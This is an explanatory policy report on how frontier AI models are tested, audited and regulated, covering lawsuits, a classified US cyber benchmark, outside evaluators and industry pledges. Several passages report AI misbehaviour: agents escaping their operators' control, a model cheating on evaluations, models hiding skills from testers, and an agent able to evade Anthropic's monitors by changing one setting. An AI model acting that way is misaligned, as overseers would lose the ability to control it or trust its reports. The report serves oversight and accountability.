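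The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves under the Unfair Competition Law. It would have to prove 400 of these violations against one defendant to match the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the total penalty could depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

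According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure outsiders did not have before the investigation. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. The number of test runs is missing, so nobody can calculate a rate. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

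In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found. That objection may bear on whether the state is being fair, but it is not a defence to the charge of misleading the public. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI itself proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. A developer could not avoid this requirement, as it can the current one, by leaving monitoring out of its framework or by arguing about what the framework meant.

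### The European code on rigorous testing

The European Union comes closer to setting a standard of evidence. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to conducting evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, such as a leaked answer. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. By the FTC's account, Workado's claim failed on external validity, because its model suited academic writing but its customers wrote marketing copy.

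Signatories must also "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse it could. A developer that tested with poor tools and reported a low score, as in the buffer-overflow example from 2024, would fall short of this even if it described the test honestly, though it might have complied with SB 53.

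The FTC's order relies on methods that a profession generally accepts, while the code calls for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. A developer therefore can't defend an outdated benchmark by saying that everybody uses it. But developers also have less certainty, since they may not know in advance which new methods a regulator will consider good enough. OpenAI's proxy tests for autonomy would be hard to defend as rigorous, because OpenAI said it lacked robust ones, but they might have been the state of the art if no better test existed.

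The code doesn't set a passing score. Like SB 53, it lets each company define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, although the company has to justify those choices.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the code. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These two requirements can conflict, because new models usually make a protocol outdated before it can be standardised. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February 2026, the Act's duties already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine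 developers for neglecting them.

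## The classified United States benchmark for cyber capability

Any developer can read the European rules on testing, though they leave much unspecified. The United States government, however, uses a classified test to measure the hacking ability of the strongest models, and the government's reviews can affect when a model is released. President Trump ordered the test in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, less than two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

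### What the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury shares the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, and with CISA, which helps protect civilian networks.

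The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. This early release may come well before the public one. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

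Who decides what is less clear. After describing the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results, the order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads this as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), read it as a power to decide when to share assessments. The phrase best fits the threshold, because that is the only thing anyone has to "determine" under the previous sentence. But someone has to apply the threshold to each model, and the order names no one else to do it.

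A developer that refuses to take part may suffer for it. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the signing, and OpenAI then waited almost two weeks for approval to release GPT-5.6 widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration politically, but a company that had watched these events would probably agree.

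### What remains secret

A White House official said the administration had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. In mid-October the text was still not public. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it.

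The public can therefore read the order but not the benchmark, the threshold or the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order never defines a covered frontier model, and that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Outsiders can't check whether the criteria are too narrow without seeing them.

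### The reported halt to public evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was publishing its own model evaluations before the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order. In a letter dated 30 June, Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish again.

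If officials gave that instruction, it was brief or narrow. In July CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a joint report with the UK's AI Security Institute on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The publications page of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also lists a later item on GLM-5.3. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because another executive order had told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

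All three models are Chinese. NIST's page lists no report since June devoted to an American frontier model, though CAISI's predecessor had published joint tests of models before their release. The new reports do include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores with margins of error for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, measured with some safeguards switched off. But developers had already released or announced these models, so the scores came too late to help anyone judge a decision about releasing them. CAISI had only a peripheral part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

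### Why a government might hide its test

If developers train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, its score overstates its ability. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes two programming tests, one public and one that CAISI wrote and kept private.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (not public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
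| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 is less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points behind on PortBench, which is hidden. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated test. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the public problems had leaked into training. A model may also be better at one benchmark's task than the other's, since SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing faults in existing software and PortBench involves rewriting a tool in another programming language.

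A danger threshold may give developers the opposite incentive, since a company that wants to avoid designation wants a low score. Hiding the tasks makes it much harder for the company to train its model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying skill intact.

Publication could also help attackers. A realistic test of advanced hacking might use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or techniques that intelligence agencies have seen foreign governments use. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted by IBM, said the government has "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems that companies lack. A test that drew on either would be useful because of information the government can't publish.

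These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide which abilities count, the standard of evidence or how often the test is wrong. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export-control rules have for decades stated public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can count the bits in a key but needs a test to measure hacking ability. De Mooy suggests that a public limit on training compute could serve as a first screen, but concedes that developers can stay below such a limit and that further training that uses little compute can add abilities without crossing it.

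### Taylor's case for a public tier

Taylor, who founded the federal testing effort at NIST in 2023, calls the classified benchmark a good first step but wants CAISI to publish a second tier of evaluations alongside it. He rejects the objection that a public test shows adversaries what to evade, saying cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and NIST chose its new quantum-resistant standards through an open process, which is why people trust them.

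NIST's open review process supports his point. In 2022 outside researchers broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before NIST had adopted it. A closed review might have missed the flaw.

Cryptographers can publish an algorithm because its security depends only on a secret key. In an AI evaluation, the tasks are more like the key, since a developer who knows them can train a model to pass or fail. The analogy therefore supports publishing the method and results while keeping at least some tasks hidden. NIST already has a programme of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July the agency launched a testbed that scores models on data kept from their developers. CAISI did much the same with PortBench, describing the test and publishing the scores but withholding the problems.

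Taylor would give the public tier some force by having government agencies require their suppliers to show which constraints testers had checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. His precedent is FIPS 140, under which NIST has validated cryptographic products since 1995. Taylor's own company could gain from such a rule, but agencies need some basis for choosing a system. A bigger limitation is that the public tier would not cover hacking at first, so it would not initially help anyone check an NSA designation. Taylor would start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material, where NIST already has working groups.

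Cyber capability can still be evaluated publicly, as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows. On 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. It completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The testers warn that the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers had deliberately built.

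Readers can use these results to do their own calculations and spot discrepancies. By the calculation behind the rule of three, no successes in 41 tasks rules out only success rates above about 7%, and even that overstates the evidence because all the flaws come from one component. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 24% on this benchmark, but CAISI's own assessment from the same month gives 21.4%. A change in the set-up may explain the difference, and readers can ask about it. Nobody outside the government could notice such a difference between two classified results.

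CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking also has some outside support, since UK AISI (2026) found the same on its own narrow cyber tasks.

### What an outsider can conclude from a designation

Someone who learns that the NSA has designated a model has to take the result on the agency's authority. The designation is some evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, because the NSA employs expert hackers and may have tested the model in ways nobody else could. As with a red team's success rate, the strength of this evidence depends on how often the agency designates models that lack the ability.

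If the benchmark designates 95% of dangerous models and only 10% of the others, a designation multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 9.5. If it instead designates 90% of the others, the odds barely change. The public has no information to distinguish these cases.

The absence of a designation is even weaker evidence. The model may have scored below the threshold, the developer may never have submitted it, or the government may have kept the result secret. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a designation provides no evidence about biological weapons or whether a model obeys its operators.

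De Mooy suggests that the government could encourage companies to take part in the review by letting them say that their models had completed it. Customers might mistake this for a safety certificate, even though a model could complete the review with the highest hacking score the NSA had ever recorded.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether a decision was honest or driven by favouritism. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, though it offers no evidence that officials have used the framework in this way.

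### Ways to check a secret test

People with security clearances could inspect the test on everyone else's behalf. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' review would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a faulty scoring program. However, the centres depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

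De Mooy asks for annual figures on the number of models the government reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes, as well as written reasons and a right of appeal for developers. Even the simplest of these figures would be informative. Suppose the NSA designated 90% of the models it reviewed, and outside experts thought about half of them had the dangerous ability. Even if the agency had caught every dangerous model, it must also have designated 80% of the others, so a designation would multiply the odds that a model was dangerous by at most 1.25.

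The NSA could also publish the benchmark's error rates without revealing any tasks. To measure them, it would need positive controls, including some models trained to hide their skills. Finding enough controls would be difficult because few companies build models strong enough to use, and several versions of one model would not count as independent trials. Even if the test flagged 20 dangerous models out of 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such models.

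A record of past decisions would take longer to build but would require less trust. On the day of each decision, the NSA could publish a cryptographic hash of its assessment, a short code that nobody could feasibly reproduce from an altered document. Once the tasks were obsolete, which may take only a year or two, the agency could release the assessment, and anyone could confirm that it had not been rewritten. False alarms would still be hard to identify. If the government delayed a designated model and companies repaired their software in the meantime, no attack would follow, and a correct warning would look unnecessary. Missed dangers would be easier to find, because a model the NSA had tested but not designated might later break into a well-defended network.

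## Outside evaluators: access, money and influence

Third-party evaluators (testers outside the developer) can publish their methods, unlike the agencies behind the classified benchmark, so readers have a better chance of judging their work. But most evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The developer also decides how long they have for testing and, in some cases, whether they may publish.

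### Who tests, and for how long

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. The best-known testers include non-profits such as METR and SecureBio, companies such as Irregular, and government bodies such as AISI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, expects outside assessments to help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developers' expertise.

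Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. The same few outside testers work for several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the known funding comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, so three outside evaluators named in a system card may share a funder.

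Outside testers usually reach a model through an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. In July 2026 some of them said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

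Short access mainly weakens claims that a model lacks a capability, since testers who find nothing in four days may have run out of time. Money also limits testers. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a company had asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of twenty could cost up to $2 million.

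Testers can't easily demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Without falsifying anything, a tester under that pressure might choose a less awkward test or word a conclusion more gently. Still, criticism doesn't always end a relationship. METR reported extensive cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach soon afterwards.

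### Who may stop publication

METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence on automated research inadequate. The review took much longer than most pre-release tests. Anthropic shared its unpublished evidence on 6 March, and METR delivered the final versions of its review on 27 April. By then, customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for more than two months.

A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication and remove sensitive information, though METR could tell readers if it had done so. Anthropic could also veto publication because the two were still piloting the process, but it did not use the veto. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, not a veto.

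An unused veto can still matter, because readers don't know what other companies have done with theirs. If a reviewer endorses a sound risk report 90% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, an endorsement multiplies the odds that the report is sound by 2.25. But if a company secretly commissioned five such reviews and vetoed the unfavourable ones, even an unsound report would get at least one endorsement 92% of the time, assuming the reviewers judged independently. An endorsement would then multiply the odds by less than 1.1.

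Anthropic's terms gave some protection against this, because METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why.

For its separate review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR judged that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to public understanding, though it thought the company could have released part of one passage. METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic's private answers led it to soften or drop some objections. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan for harmful incentives in the model's training had failed on 4% of the training environments, and that people had checked those instead. Readers mostly have to trust METR's account of these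 answers.

### Working inside the company

Some risks don't show up through an API. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

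The trial uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could remove the label by changing a single setting and escape monitoring entirely. Prompting the model from outside would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the monitoring system.

Embedded evaluators could also watch a model change during training. In one training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who tested only the finished model would have missed the rise. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a dangerous model could act during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument.

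But an evaluator can work in a company's offices and still lack the evidence they need. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach. They couldn't query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here, because "employee-like access" may add little to the company's own account if the company chooses which logs an evaluator sees.

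Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators request any further information and requiring the developer to give a specific reason for refusing. Under their proposal, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The developer could remove only sensitive material, and evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. Developers reasonably worry about trade secrets and about documents that a court might later demand. Staff might also speak less freely with an evaluator in the room. Banks and nuclear plants face similar problems but still admit inspectors.

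### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a good evaluation may change nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluations. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

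The researchers identified 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found that 40 of the 211 had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

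Companies may have dealt with some of the 86% of serious findings they seem to have ignored. A company may repair a fault without saying who found it, perhaps for legal reasons or because its own staff already knew. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The count also depends on the researchers' judgment of which responses were proportionate. Casper also co-wrote the proposal for embedded assessments, so he is not neutral on whether outside evaluation needs strengthening.

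Unless a company says it has fixed a problem, people outside it can't tell whether it has, and testers can't know whether an old warning still applies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company document its correction and that the evaluators test again, also checking that the fix hasn't broken something else. It also proposes that each evaluation produce a public statement of its scope, result and limitations.

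### Four levels of audit

Evaluations usually test how a model behaves, while audits also check whether the company does what it claims to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit can establish.

- At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The conclusions mostly concern that system.
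- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risks across the company.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust and covers the relevant systems, procedures and risks more fully.
- At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and the auditor can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

The July breach shows how the first two levels differ. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been accurate and still missed the research model mainly responsible, which OpenAI was not monitoring. An AAL-2 auditor who asked which internal models OpenAI monitored might have found that this one was left out.

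Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels infeasible at present, so nobody can yet offer assurance that a company isn't hiding anything important, which is what people may expect from an audit. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain business or influence from auditing, but they also warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise without good standards.

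They want audit conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a change to the model or its surrounding software. A company's annual accounts describe a year that has ended, so they stay true even if the company later changes its business. An AI audit is more like a restaurant inspection, which is weak evidence about the kitchen after the owner replaces the cook.

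### Enron and the auditor's other contracts

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. It approved accounts that hid large debts and exaggerated profits. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed the next year after a conviction for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

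A partner at Andersen who rejected the accounts would have put $52 million a year in fees at risk, though the fees don't prove that anyone there knowingly sold a favourable opinion. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also made committees of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

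Anthropic's choice of embedded evaluator raises a similar concern. In September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would do this work with employee-like access. Accenture also partners with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, but outsiders usually can't tell until it is too late, which is why the rules that followed Enron exist.

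Non-profit evaluators have milder conflicts of interest. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets some free computing power. It has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody able to do the work.

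Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm. They also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, an auditor would not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

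### The pledges of September 2026

The companies began promising more outside scrutiny in September, after a summer of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to continuing embedded assessments, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators similar access. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motivation to look hard for faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find.

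On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company would set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a board committee evaluate the reports. An internal team would also check the controls. Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for their tests and carries no penalties.

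David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had objected to the earlier pledges on related grounds, saying that outside testers can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour unless somebody can require it to fix them. Her organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

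The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the accord's flexibility, including the companies' freedom to choose auditors without government licensing. That freedom also lets a company look for a lenient auditor. Cato adds that the FTC could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But a promise of "robust" internal controls would be much harder to enforce than Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

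According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, the pledges go little further than the companies' existing ones. The newsletter describes the companies' agreement to meet regularly about safety standards as more promising, and says it might ease their fear of antitrust lawsuits. State law already requires more than the pledges in one respect. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its AI safety law.

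The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. The six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also start work a month before the standards they are meant to audit against are in place.

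CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement describing the internal team and the auditor as hired "to monitor model safety". If an auditor ran part of the monitoring, it would later have to assess its own work, as Andersen did at Enron. The companies could avoid this by separating monitoring from auditing in their contracts.

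### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a body that could supply the missing standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

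*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

Without a regulator, the body would lack much of FINRA's power. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees its rules. An AI company that disliked a voluntary body's ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

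The AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organisers had not decided whether the body would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Critics fear that the founders could write standards that keep competitors out.

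The companies can reply that the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. They also know the technology better than any legislature. Common rules on reporting incidents would be useful even if the body did nothing else, because outsiders could then compare companies. Certifying auditors is more sensitive, because companies that control the certifier could indirectly control who inspects them. 李 reports that METR's head, Beth Barnes, was among the possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list. An adviser from an evaluation group would bring expertise, but should stay out of decisions about certifying that group or its rivals.

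### Being trusted and deserving trust

Americans seem to favor outside testing. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, most American adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that more than seven in ten voters in an autumn 2026 Quinnipiac University poll preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails. That question didn't cover who should do the testing.

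Neither result shows that the public trusts any particular evaluator. Probably few respondents knew who funds METR or how long SecureBio had access to Astra. People who want "independent experts" may not consider a consulting firm independent if it also promotes the developer's products.

Eastland reports that the Trump administration was also wary of the groups best suited to evaluating AI because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Evaluators who fear AI might well be too quick to see danger, and a shared bias is more plausible because their funding is concentrated.

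How much this matters depends on the finding. The trick that got around Anthropic's monitors worked regardless of what METR's staff believe about AI, and Anthropic's engineers could try it themselves. METR's opinion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low rests more on judgment, so its staff's views and relationships matter more. That opinion was the opposite of what Sacks would expect from such a group. METR also criticised Anthropic's evidence, although it had reason to stay on good terms with the company. Each conclusion is more believable because it went against one of METR's suspected biases.

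Reputation is a poor substitute for this kind of check, since investors trusted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, until Enron failed. A better measure is how many faults an evaluator misses. To estimate this, a developer could plant known weaknesses in a copy of its monitoring system and count how many the evaluator finds. It could also have two teams search independently, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

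Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team caught half of what the first team found, so it probably caught about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious weaknesses and miss the subtle ones.
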